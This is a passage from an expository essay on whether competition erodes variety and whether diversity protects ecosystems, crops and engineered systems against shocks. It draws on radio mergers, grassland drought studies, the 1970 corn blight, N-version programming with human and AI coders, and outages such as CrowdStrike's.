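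In *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, Sweeting (2010) found a less favourable result for music radio. Companies that bought a competing station tended to make it less like their own, but the merged stations became more like the remaining competitors. Total variety did not increase, and the merged stations gained listeners at the expense of other stations with the same format.

The radio studies deal with choice for listeners, not protection against shocks. A company with one jazz station and one country station offers more choice than two rival country stations do, but both formats may go off the air if the company goes bankrupt. Duplicate stations can also serve as spares. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel calculate that a planner would close 50 to 60% of the stations in most formats. Their planner considers only the welfare of stations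 and advertisers, so it places no value on having a second jazz station in case the first fails.

### When popularity adds value

Crowding makes some designs less attractive, but others become more attractive as more people use them. A common type of tractor, for example, has cheaper parts and more mechanics who can repair it. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies describes buyers with different tastes who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them.

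Suppose half the buyers value tractor model A five points more than model B, and the other half value B five points more than A. Each sale of either model makes that model worth two points more to all later buyers. While neither model is more than two sales ahead, all buyers choose their favourite. Once one leads by three sales, its lead is worth six points, so even buyers who prefer the other model choose the leader, and the trailing model never sells again. If the two kinds of buyer arrive at random, one model reaches a three-sale lead after nine sales on average.

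Economists call this lock-in. Either tractor can win, and nobody will find out whether the loser would have been better after a thousand sales. This resembles the field where each plant species harmed its rival more than itself, so the first to arrive kept the ground. Variety can disappear even when no firm performs badly, because buyers can eliminate it by each making a sensible choice.

Both tractors would stay on the market if each earlier sale made a tractor worth two points *less*, perhaps because its owners had to queue for the same few mechanics. Even buyers who preferred A would then choose B once A was three sales ahead, so neither tractor could ever lead by more than three sales.

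### Is competition ever that strong?

These models run competition until it reaches a final outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz objects to that picture in his 2019 essay *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a reply to *Meditations on Moloch* by Scott Alexander, who also wrote the essay on slack. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for competition that forces everyone to give up whatever doesn't help them win. Mowshowitz thinks the pessimism comes from an instinct that people must make any sacrifice that makes them more competitive, because otherwise someone who did make it would defeat them. This assumes that the world is close to perfect competition, at least in the long run. He lists many counterexamples, including that employers often pay more than the minimum wage, that most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on the military, and that foragers never entirely died out after farming was invented.

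His examples are good evidence against the strong form of the first link, in which competition rewards only present performance. But most of them concern slack, and an industry with slack can still be uniform, as when a monopolist under no pressure uses a single design for everything. The foragers are an example of variety, but they are now such a small share of humanity that they add almost nothing to the effective number of ways people get food.

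Weak competition may also be enough to eliminate weaker designs if it lasts, just as a 1% disadvantage was enough to eliminate the animals with incomplete eyes in Alexander's example. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when better designs spread slowly or when conditions change so often that no design stays at a disadvantage for long.

### The conditions that decide

Five conditions do most of the work in these cases.

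| Condition | Variety shrinks when | Variety lasts when |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for being different | rivals lose little by sharing a design | crowding or price cuts punish similarity |
| Number of niches | one kind of performance decides success | customers or habitats differ |
| Returns to scale | a design improves as more people use it | a design gets worse as more people use it |
| Ease of imitation | copies are cheap and work as well as the original | copying is slow, costly or inexact |
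| Strength of selection | gaps in performance are large and quickly fatal | gaps are small, or change direction |

No single condition determines whether competition reduces variety, because one condition can offset another. In the earlier example, eight firms had settled on two peaks, four at design 000 with a score of 0.60 and four at design 111 with a score of 0.90. All eight ended up at 111 because any number of firms could use it without loss. Suppose instead that each additional firm on a peak lowers the score of every firm there by 0.10. The four firms at 111 then score 0.60 each, and the four at 000 score 0.30. One firm gains by copying 111, because its score rises from 0.30 to 0.50. A second firm would gain nothing, because it would score 0.40 at 111 and already scores 0.40 at 000 once the first firm has left. Copying is as easy as before, but it stops with five firms at 111 and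 three at 000, so a shock that ruins 111 leaves three firms with a working design.

A large enough gap in performance outweighs the effect of crowding. If 111 started at 1.40, all eight firms would move there, because each would score 0.70 there with the others, but only 0.60 alone at 000.

With increasing returns, competition can eliminate one of two equally good designs. Suppose each design scores 0.60 with one firm using it, and each additional firm raises that score by 0.10, perhaps because more users attract better suppliers. With four firms on each design, all eight score 0.90. The first firm to switch, for whatever reason, scores 1.00, and each firm that follows scores higher still, until only one design remains.

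## Does diversity protect ecosystems and crops against shocks?

When eight firms end up with one design, losing the other seven designs matters only if some of them would have worked better after conditions changed. The third link in the chain is the assumption that some would have. Ecologists and plant breeders have tested this idea for longer than most researchers, because droughts and diseases often strike fields and the harvest is easy to weigh afterwards.

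### How much safety do numbers give?

Suppose a farmer divides her land equally among $n$ crops. Each crop's yield varies from year to year with variance $\sigma^2$, a standard measure of how widely results spread around their average. Any two crops have the correlation $r$, which is 0 if their good and bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total consists of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair of crops. Taking the average instead of the total divides all of this by $n^2$:

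$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)r\right]$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Number of crops | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |

Ten uncorrelated crops remove nine-tenths of the variance. If the correlation $r$ is 0.5, ten crops remove less than half, and adding ninety more removes very little of the rest, because the variance cannot fall below $r$. Two uncorrelated crops are therefore slightly steadier than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, use the same expression to measure how closely the species in a community fluctuate together when their environment changes.

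The formula measures response diversity for one kind of shock at a time. The farmer can estimate from her records how closely her crops' yields move together in dry years, but she can't estimate this for a new fungus until it arrives.

### The insurance hypothesis

*Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (Yachi and Loreau, 1999) presents a mathematical model of the old intuition that variety insures an ecosystem. Each species has a productivity between 0 and 1 that varies with conditions. The model covers two extreme cases. In one, the species don't affect each other, and the community's productivity is their average. In the other, competition lets the species best suited to current conditions take over, so the community is always as productive as its most productive species.

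If the species react independently and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a single species averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Ten non-competing species also average 0.50, but the standard deviation drops to 0.09. Ten competing species average 0.91, because one of them is nearly always doing well, and their standard deviation is 0.08. Yachi and Loreau call the drop in variability the buffering effect and the rise in the average the performance-enhancing effect. Both vanish if all the species react in exactly the same way. When species compete, one whose best result is below another's worst adds nothing.

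Competition is useful in this model because it allows the species doing best at the time to take over. But the model keeps every species available, even those that did badly the year before. If competition eliminates a species after ten poor years, that species can't take over in the eleventh. The insurance therefore depends on unsuccessful species surviving in small numbers, as seeds in the soil, or in a neighbouring field.

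Early species losses may also give little warning of a later drop in productivity. In the competitive case with $n$ species, average productivity is $n/(n+1)$. Cutting a hundred species to ten lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.91, while cutting ten to one lowers it to 0.50. Someone who saw only the first ninety losses could reasonably conclude that most species were redundant. Yachi and Loreau expect this abrupt decline where species have highly variable responses, which they think may be true of temperate ecosystems. They expect a more gradual decline where responses vary little.

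Loreau and de Mazancourt argue that competition generally doesn't make a community steadier, even though one competitor's loss is another's gain. In their model of equally matched species, competition often makes populations fluctuate less in step, but it also makes them fluctuate more, and the two effects cancel exactly in the community's total mass. Competition also reduces that total, which leaves the community more exposed to chance variation in births and deaths. The steadiness comes mainly from differences in how species react to their environment and how fast they recover, and from anything that weakens competition.

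### A drought in Minnesota

The best-known field test comes from Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where researchers studying fertiliser had added nitrogen at different rates to 207 grassland plots. They were tracking the plots when the worst drought in 50 years struck in 1987 and 1988. In *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, Tilman and Downing (1994) compared the plots before and during the drought and found that those with more plant species kept more of their growth. Each further species lost made a bigger difference than the one before, much as in the insurance model.

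The plots seem to show several steps in the claim at once. Extra nitrogen makes plants compete harder for light, the weaker competitors disappear, and the remaining plants cope badly with drought. The nitrogen is also the study's main weakness. The ecologist Michael Huston objected that fertiliser changes which species grow as well as how many, so the species-poor plots may have suffered because nitrogen had favoured plants that need a lot of water. Tilman, Isbell and Cowles (2014), in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning*, list this among several objections that set off a long debate about "hidden treatments" in such studies.

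Tilman and his colleagues answered with statistical checks that took account of up to 20 other factors, and the effect of diversity remained. But in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (1999), Tilman accepts that a study that doesn't control diversity directly will always be open to other explanations. Experimenters later dealt with this problem by sowing plots with different numbers of species. In 2015 Forest Isbell and colleagues pooled the results of many such grassland experiments and found that productivity changed less during climate extremes in plots with more species. This is stronger evidence than the Minnesota drought because the experimenters chose each plot's species at random.

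Diversity doesn't always protect ecosystems. In *Effects of extreme rainfall events are independent of plant species richness*, Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2019) found no such benefit in an experimental grassland. *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands* reports that plant diversity matters more during extreme weather in drier grasslands than in wetter ones, but that forests don't show this pattern.

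Even at Cedar Creek, diversity gave less protection than the simple formula would suggest for unrelated species. Tilman measures stability as average abundance divided by its standard deviation, and assumes that the variance of a species' abundance rises with its average abundance $m$ as $cm^z$. If $N$ equally common, independent species share a fixed total $m$, each has variance $c(m/N)^z$, and the variance of the total is $N$ times that. Compared with a single species, the whole community's stability changes by the factor

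$$N^{(z-1)/2}$$

If $z = 2$, a species that is half as common fluctuates half as much, and ten species are 3.2 times as stable as one. In the Minnesota plots, $z$ was about 1.3 because scarce species fluctuated more relative to their abundance than common ones did. At that value, ten species are only 1.4 times as stable as one.

Under the same assumptions, adding species makes each species less stable even as the community becomes more stable. Each species' stability changes by the factor $N^{z/2-1}$, which is 0.45 for ten species and $z = 1.3$. Tilman found both changes in the plots. Pitzer and colleagues found something similar in Germany, where grasslands with more response diversity kept their function but lost species. If an industry works the same way, customers could get steady output while each firm becomes less secure.

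During the drought in Minnesota, some species became more common than ever before, which partly made up for the decline of others. Across all the plots, this compensation offset about a fifth of the summed variances. But it didn't explain why diverse plots were steadier, since it weakened as diversity increased in three of the four fields. Most of the benefit of diversity came from simple averaging across species.

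Critics also proposed that diverse plots do well because they are more likely to contain one outstanding species. If the aim is a bigger harvest in normal conditions, diversity then seems unnecessary, because a farmer could plant that species alone. But nobody knows beforehand which species will do best in an unforeseen shock. If one species in ten can withstand a certain disease, a field with one randomly chosen species has a 10% chance of containing a survivor, a field with ten has about a 65% chance, and a field with thirty has about a 96% chance. The effect that critics saw as a statistical artefact is therefore a large part of how diversity protects against shocks.

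### When more species make a system less stable

In 1958 the ecologist Charles Elton proposed that diverse communities are more stable, and most of his colleagues agreed. Robert May undermined this consensus in 1972 with a calculation about randomly assembled systems.

Suppose a system contains $S$ species, and each would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if the others stayed constant. Each species affects any other with probability $C$, called the connectance. The effects are random, as likely to be positive as negative, and have a typical size of $s$. A large system of this kind almost certainly returns to balance after a small push if

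$$s\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1.

Each species is affected by about $SC$ others. Some push it up and others push it down, so their effects partly cancel and the combined effect grows only with the square root of $SC$. The system is stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than each species' tendency to correct itself. With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, each species is affected by about ten others, and $s$ must be below 0.32. With 1,000 species and the same connectance, each is affected by about a hundred, and $s$ must be below 0.10. Adding species does no harm in May's model if each still interacts with only ten others, because the limit on $s$ depends on the number of interactions per species.

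Real food webs with hundreds of species persist, so they must differ from May's random systems. One difference is that predation dampens changes in population. When rabbits multiply, foxes do too, and the additional foxes reduce the number of rabbits. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that this pattern allows much larger or more tightly connected systems than May's limit does. Competition has the opposite effect, since a species that grows weakens its competitor and can then grow more. Real communities also differ because unstable combinations of species have already lost members, so ecologists study the combinations that survived.

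May was also asking whether every species returns to its usual numbers, whereas a farmer wants to know whether the total harvest stays steady. He suggested in an afterthought to his 1973 book that ecosystems might be steadier than the populations in them. The results from the Minnesota plots fit this possibility well, though Tilman and colleagues write that ecologists generally overlooked it for two decades.

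Diversity can make a community steadier from day to day but less resistant to warming. In *Biodiversity increases and decreases ecosystem stability*, Pennekamp, Pontarp and colleagues (2018) filled 690 small containers with one to six species of microbes that feed on bacteria. They kept the containers at six temperatures and sampled them 19 times over 40 days. At every temperature, containers with more species had a steadier total mass of microbes. But warmth reduced the total mass more in those containers.

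This probably happened because many of the species reacted to warming in a similar way, which left little to cushion the effect, as the team explains in an account for TheScienceBreaker. Response diversity may even have been lower in the containers with more species. This case fits the high-$r$ column of the table, where adding members does little, but here adding species also had a real drawback.

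Whether diversity made these communities more stable overall depends on how each kind of stability is valued. If both kinds count equally and their value rises in proportion to the amount of stability, the effects of diversity cancel out. Pennekamp and colleagues also tried a scale on which stability has little value until it nears a threshold and gains little more beyond it. Depending on where they set the threshold, communities with a medium number of species had either the highest or the lowest overall stability.

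Such conflicts may be rare, but nobody knows how rare. The team reviewed 30 comparisons between two kinds of stability, including their own. Diversity affected both kinds in the same direction in seven comparisons and in opposite directions in three, while the other 20 showed no clear connection. Only seven of the 30 included an analysis of the causes of both kinds of stability, and response diversity was involved in five of those.

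Response diversity also matters for microbes in water systems. According to *The illusion of functional stability*, having many kinds of microbes with the genes for a task protects against shocks only if those microbes use the genes differently as conditions change.

### The corn blight of 1970

The best agricultural example for the claim involves a labour-saving way to produce hybrid corn seed. Hybrid corn, which comes from crossing two parent lines, yields well, but making the seed used to take a great deal of work. A seed company grows the two lines in neighbouring rows so that pollen from one can fertilise the other. Every corn plant is both male and female, so workers had to walk along the rows and remove the pollen-releasing tassels from all the mother plants.

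Breeders avoided this by using mother plants with a trait known as Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. These plants produce no working pollen, so companies didn't need workers to pull their tassels. The trait lies outside the cell nucleus, in a part of the cell that plants inherit only from their mother, so breeders could add it to many mother lines while keeping the rest of each line's genes. Companies that still paid for hand work had higher costs, and by 1970 most American hybrid seed carried the Texas trait.

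Most hybrids in the seed catalogues at the time had inherited the same cytoplasm from their mothers, much as the carmakers in Manheim's example all depended on one pigment factory. The hybrids came from competing companies and differed in height, yield and ripening time. Their reactions to drought or frost may also have differed usefully. A count of hybrids would have given a high figure for variety despite the shared cytoplasm.

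Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that thrives in warm, damp weather, had been a minor problem until a new form, race T, caused the 1970 epidemic. Race T made a toxin to which plants with the Texas trait were particularly sensitive, and the epidemic destroyed more than 15% of the American corn crop. *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis*, a study of the same fungus in China, puts the American losses at more than a billion dollars.

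Breeders still had seed of older lines without the trait. The industry recovered by going back to these lines and to pulling tassels, a more expensive method it had nearly abandoned. South Africa's breeding programmes also withdrew the Texas trait after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize foliar fungal*, a review of corn diseases in Africa.

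This case supports the claim better than the Irish potato famine does, because competition to sell cheaper seed spread the trait, and the shared trait made the blight so severe.

The second link held only partly. Ordinary mother lines had mostly left the market, but companies still had the old seed, and the quick recovery depended on it. Without it, breeders would have had to find or make a resistant replacement while the disease continued to spread. More than four-fifths of the 1970 crop survived, so the failure was costly but far from a collapse of the food supply.

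The epidemic is weak evidence for the fourth link. The Texas trait replaced human labour, and the saving gave companies a reason to adopt it. But people still bred the plants and chose the seed, so the case does not show what happens when machines make those decisions.

### Uniformity can create the shock

The formula for averages assumes that shocks come from outside and would be just as frequent whatever the farmer planted. That is true of droughts but not of diseases, which depend on their hosts. A fungus that attacks only one kind of plant does far better where that plant is widespread.

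Suppose each infected plant passes the disease to three neighbours in a field where every plant is susceptible. One infected plant then leads to 243 new infections in the fifth round. If only half the plants are susceptible and they are well mixed with the rest, each infection leads to 1.5 more on average, and the fifth round has about 8 new infections. If a quarter are susceptible, each infection leads to 0.75 more on average and the outbreak dies out. Planting half the field with a resistant variety reduces the damage by much more than half, because it also protects the susceptible plants.

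Mixing crop varieties has reduced disease on real farms. In 2000, Youyong Zhu and colleagues reported on a large trial in Yunnan, in southern China, where farmers planted a valuable sticky rice in rows among hybrid rice. The sticky rice was prone to blast, a fungal disease, and the hybrids resisted it. Blast was much less severe on the sticky rice in the mixed fields than where it grew alone. The farmers could keep growing the variety customers wanted, and they needed only two kinds of rice, chosen because they reacted differently to the main threat.

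This method works against a known disease, but Race T could spread because breeders had filled the country with susceptible plants before anyone had reason to protect them. A new strain that can attack a common plant also has more hosts to infect than one that can attack a rare plant, so the most successful varieties may attract the most dangerous diseases. In the wild this helps rare species persist, but on a farm people decide what to sow each year.

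Delphine Renard and David Tilman found in 2019 that countries growing a more diverse set of crops had steadier total harvests. Their measure of diversity, like the effective number of types, took account of how evenly countries divided their production among crops. Countries differ in many other ways, and comparisons of this sort can't rule out all of them as explanations. But the result agrees with the grassland experiments, where researchers controlled the number of species directly.

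### Why farmers still plant one crop

Even if mixtures are steadier and sometimes more productive, farmers may have good reason to grow monocultures, as many do. Tilman and colleagues report that across hundreds of studies, diverse mixtures were about twice as productive as single species grown alone. But they compare a mixture with the average of its species grown alone, whereas a farmer can choose to plant the most productive one.

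Suppose five species grown alone would yield 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 tonnes on the same field, for an average of 4. A mixture that yields 8 tonnes doubles that average but still yields 20% less than the best species. Some mixtures yield more than their best species, especially if the species use different resources. However, Yachi and Loreau cite plant experiments in which mixtures of two species often yielded about as much as the better one alone. A farmer growing such a mixture would have to sow and harvest two crops that ripen at different times and may need different machines, without getting a larger harvest.

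A mixture is worth planting only if its steadier harvest makes up for any loss in average yield. Suppose the best crop yields 10 tonnes in a normal year and 2 in a blight year, while the mixture yields 8 and 6. If blight comes with probability $p$, the single crop averages $10 - 8p$ and the mixture $8 - 2p$. The mixture has the higher average only if blight strikes more often than one year in three. If it strikes one year in twenty, the farmer gives up an average of 1.7 tonnes a year for the steadier harvest.

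She might still choose the mixture if she couldn't survive a bad year. If she needs at least 4 tonnes every year to pay her debts and plants the single crop, the first blight will ruin her. If blight strikes one year in twenty on average, she has about a 64% chance of ruin within twenty years. The mixture removes this risk, as long as she can live on its lower yield in years without blight. That may be difficult if her neighbours' larger harvests push down the price of grain.

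Crop insurance or government disaster aid also changes the farmer's decision, because she can plant the most productive crop and let someone else cover the rare loss. An insurer can cover these losses when they are unrelated, since only a few farms fail each year and the others pay premiums. When a blight attacks the same seed on every farm, all the claims arrive at once. Her choice of crop also affects her neighbours, because a field of susceptible plants spreads disease to theirs, and she doesn't pay for their losses.

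## Does optimised engineering fail when conditions change?

A farmer who plants only her highest-yielding crop relies on next year's weather and diseases to resemble last year's. Engineers also rely on the past. They can't protect a bridge or a program against everything, so they put most of their effort into the hazards that experience suggests are likely. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle called the result highly optimised tolerance. They argued that an optimised design copes very well with the hazards its designers planned for, but becomes unusually sensitive to design flaws and to hazards they didn't plan for.

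### A forest with well-placed firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over everywhere the spark might land.

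If the forester plants at random, the yield rises until trees fill about 59% of the cells. Beyond that point most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each in the cell that most improved the expected yield, given a map of where sparks usually fall. The best of these forests had yields above 0.9. Their empty cells formed firebreaks, spaced closely where sparks were common and widely where they were rare. Most fires therefore stayed small, but an occasional spark between the widely spaced firebreaks could burn a large patch.

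One extra tree in the wrong cell of this forest can let a fire through a firebreak, whereas an extra tree in a random forest makes little difference. If sparks start to fall evenly over the whole grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because every cell is then equally likely to be hit and large patches contain more cells. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not describe real forestry. But it shows how one decision, where to put the firebreaks, can produce both the high yield and the new weakness.

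The trade-off is easier to calculate in a version without a map. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a model with a list of hazards, a probability for each, and a limited amount of protection to divide among them. Suppose a town faces one disaster a year, a flood with probability 0.9 or a fire with probability 0.1. It has four units of protection, and the loss from a disaster is 1 divided by the protection against it. If the town spends $r$ units on floods, its expected loss is

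$$\frac{0.9}{r} + \frac{0.1}{4-r}$$

The town should move protection from fires to floods until moving a little more would raise expected fire losses as much as it lowers expected flood losses. That happens when $0.9/r^2 = 0.1/(4-r)^2$, which gives $r = 3$. Floods are nine times as likely as fires but get only three times the protection, because each further unit helps less than the one before.

| Units for floods and fires | Expected loss | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
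|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 3 and 1 split is the best one for the expected hazards and the worst one after the swap. Over many years, it still does better than the even split unless the probabilities are swapped in more than about 19% of them. The split in the middle row does 0.03 worse than the 3 and 1 split in an ordinary year but 0.29 better in a swapped one, so a town that is even slightly unsure of its probabilities should probably choose something like it. A firm that has to match its rivals' costs every year may feel unable to do the same.

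An even split protects the town if its probabilities are wrong, but none of these splits helps against a hazard nobody listed, such as an earthquake. For unlisted hazards, the town needs spare resources it can use for many purposes, such as savings or a rescue crew with general training.

### How much does caution cost?

Caution sacrifices little performance in the forest model too. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, point out that a forester who maximises the average yield will have disastrous fires fairly often, even if the map of sparks is right and every firebreak is sound. They gave the forester an aversion to large losses and recalculated the best layout. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate aversion and to 0.888 with a strong one. Very large fires became much rarer, and fires that burn the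 whole forest disappeared.

Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such forests would also cope better with misplaced trees and changed sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. They warn that caution could reduce performance more in other models. Carlson and Doyle make a stronger claim about the trade-off in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), which presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems rather than an accident of evolution or engineering. The forest results are compatible with that, but they suggest that a designer has a good deal of choice about how far to take the trade-off.

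Competition may remove that choice. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (2002) models competing organisms as grids like the forest, with fitness that depends on how many occupied cells they keep after a loss. Mutation and selection alone produced organisms with barriers against the common disturbances, so highly optimised tolerance doesn't require a designer. Newman and colleagues agree that blind evolution might just maximise yield, but they add that selection might favour cautious designs in the long run because those survive rare events. The outcome should depend on whether a rare event occurs before the cautious designs have disappeared.

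### Why a spare copy can fail too

Engineers often protect a system by adding a spare. Carlson and Doyle mention the crash of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, as an example of how software makes modern systems vulnerable. The crash also shows the limits of spares. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, both running software from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and about 37 seconds after ignition one number became too large for the space the program allowed it. The backup unit shut down first. The main unit, which was running the same program, shut down less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

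The second unit provided slack but no diversity. Slack alone is little help against software faults, because programs don't wear out. The Space Shuttle had both slack and diversity. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, writes that four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical code and monitored one another, while a fifth had completely different code.

Different programs may still share a fault if their programmers worked from the same requirements. As Ganssle notes, if those requirements are imperfect, every version will fail even if the code is perfect.

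In the 1970s, software engineers proposed using the Shuttle's kind of variety systematically. In "N-version programming", several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each answer. Almost all of the benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

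### Do separately written programs fail separately?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to qualify. They then ran all the qualifying programs on a million random inputs.

They compared the joint failures with what independence would predict. If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs, the chance that two or more independent programs fail on the same input is

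$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one fails. Multiplying the result by a million gives the expected number of joint failures.

Even the worst of the students' programs failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed.

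The students didn't need to copy each other for this to happen. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out an explanation that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published in 1985, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $b$ and $t$ be the chances that two programs fail on a given input. The chance that both fail, averaged over all inputs, is

$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

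Assuming independence accounts for only the first term. The second term is the covariance, which is positive when inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. If one input in a hundred is hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, each fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.0025% of them. Both actually fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many, even though the two programs fail independently on any particular input.

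The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs built by deliberately different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided that problems that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is another form of response diversity, and it depends on how the methods differ rather than on the number of teams.

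### The same test with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare, partly because it meant paying for the same program several times. AI has made extra versions cheap, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and correct code by themselves. They gave the original specification to 23 models, run through five coding tools, and asked each model for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on a million further inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would be expected, but the team counted 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) questions the statistical approximation used in both experiments when failures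 are this rare, but accepts that the gap is far too large for the approximation to matter.

Nearly all of these joint failures seem to come from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them, especially when the points lie almost in a line. The programs in each language failed together on exactly 419 inputs, which was also the highest number of failures for any group of three voting programs. Changing the model, the tool or the language often didn't remove the mistake.

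Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one very bad program, which any two better programs can outvote. The published figures are consistent with a mistake shared by about 18 of the 48 programs. In that case, a program picked at random would have the mistake 38% of the time, and at least two programs in a random group of three would have it 31% of the time. Voting removed most errors that were peculiar to one program but left the shared one nearly as likely as before.

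A result from one specification may not generalise. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of wording the request. They discarded programs that failed basic checks. For each pair of remaining programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this count with the number expected by chance, given how many tests each failed in total.

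On average, 65.9% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The share rose to 71.8% on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, where a backup would be most useful. A vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved 24% of that gain. Changing the model made the most difference, changing the language made a little, and rewording the request made almost none.

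The calculation treats every test as equally hard, so some of the overlap must come from tests that are hard for everyone. That overlap still weakens the vote, through the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described. The choice of models is a better reason for caution, because several of the twelve were small or old, and the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways. Newer models might do better, although Ron and colleagues used more recent ones and still found a large shared fault.

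### Everyone on the same software

Most organisations run only one program for each job, and it is often the one everybody else runs. In November 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread through the early internet by exploiting flaws in a common version of the Unix operating system. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had become an expert on computer intrusions, wrote in 1989 that it infected only a couple of thousand of the network's 50,000 computers because many of the others ran different systems.

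By 2003, nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. In September, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that a single attack could now spread to almost every computer. They blamed this uniformity on a lack of competition. They also thought Microsoft had tied its programs closely to Windows to make it hard for customers to leave, and that this made the software more complicated and therefore less secure. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a critical industry.

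The trade association that published the report represented some of Microsoft's rivals, which made the report easy to dismiss. Other security specialists raised more interesting objections. Marcus Ranum was an early critic, and in 2010 Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, conceded several points to him. Schneier agreed that two computers with the same operating system are less alike than two potatoes of the same variety, because they have different settings, firewalls and updates. He also agreed that running two systems costs more, and that one system that experts have secured may be safer than two that nobody in the company knows well. He thought two systems give far less protection than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and that a network with both is open to attacks on either.

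The strength of that last objection depends on which outcome the company most needs to avoid. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that attackers find before the system's maker does, and the flaws are independent. A company that uses one system has a 10% chance of an intrusion that can reach every machine. A company that splits its machines between two systems has a 19% chance of some intrusion but only a 1% chance that attackers can reach every machine. A firm with one secret formula, for which any intrusion is a disaster, should therefore choose a single system, while a hospital that must keep at least some of its computers running should prefer two.

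### When a shared component fails

Four recent failures show what dependence on one component can do without any attacker. Faults in the suppliers' own systems caused all of them.

| Failure | Shared component | Scale | Duration and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | security software on Windows | about 8.5 million computers | faulty file online for 78 minutes; about 97% of machines back after six days, many repaired by hand |
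| Amazon, 19–20 October 2025 | database and server systems in one region | thousands of companies in many countries | database down for almost 3 hours; full recovery after more than 14 |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | network that delivers and protects websites | many large sites, including X and ChatGPT | main failure about 3 hours; full recovery after almost 6 |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | the same network | about 28% of its web traffic | about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed a change |

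CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to catch attacks early. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine file with new rules for recognising attacks. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier files had never made real use of the 21st, so neither tests nor months of ordinary operation had exposed the fault. Ariane 5 failed in much the same way, when a program with a good record received an input outside the range it had handled before.

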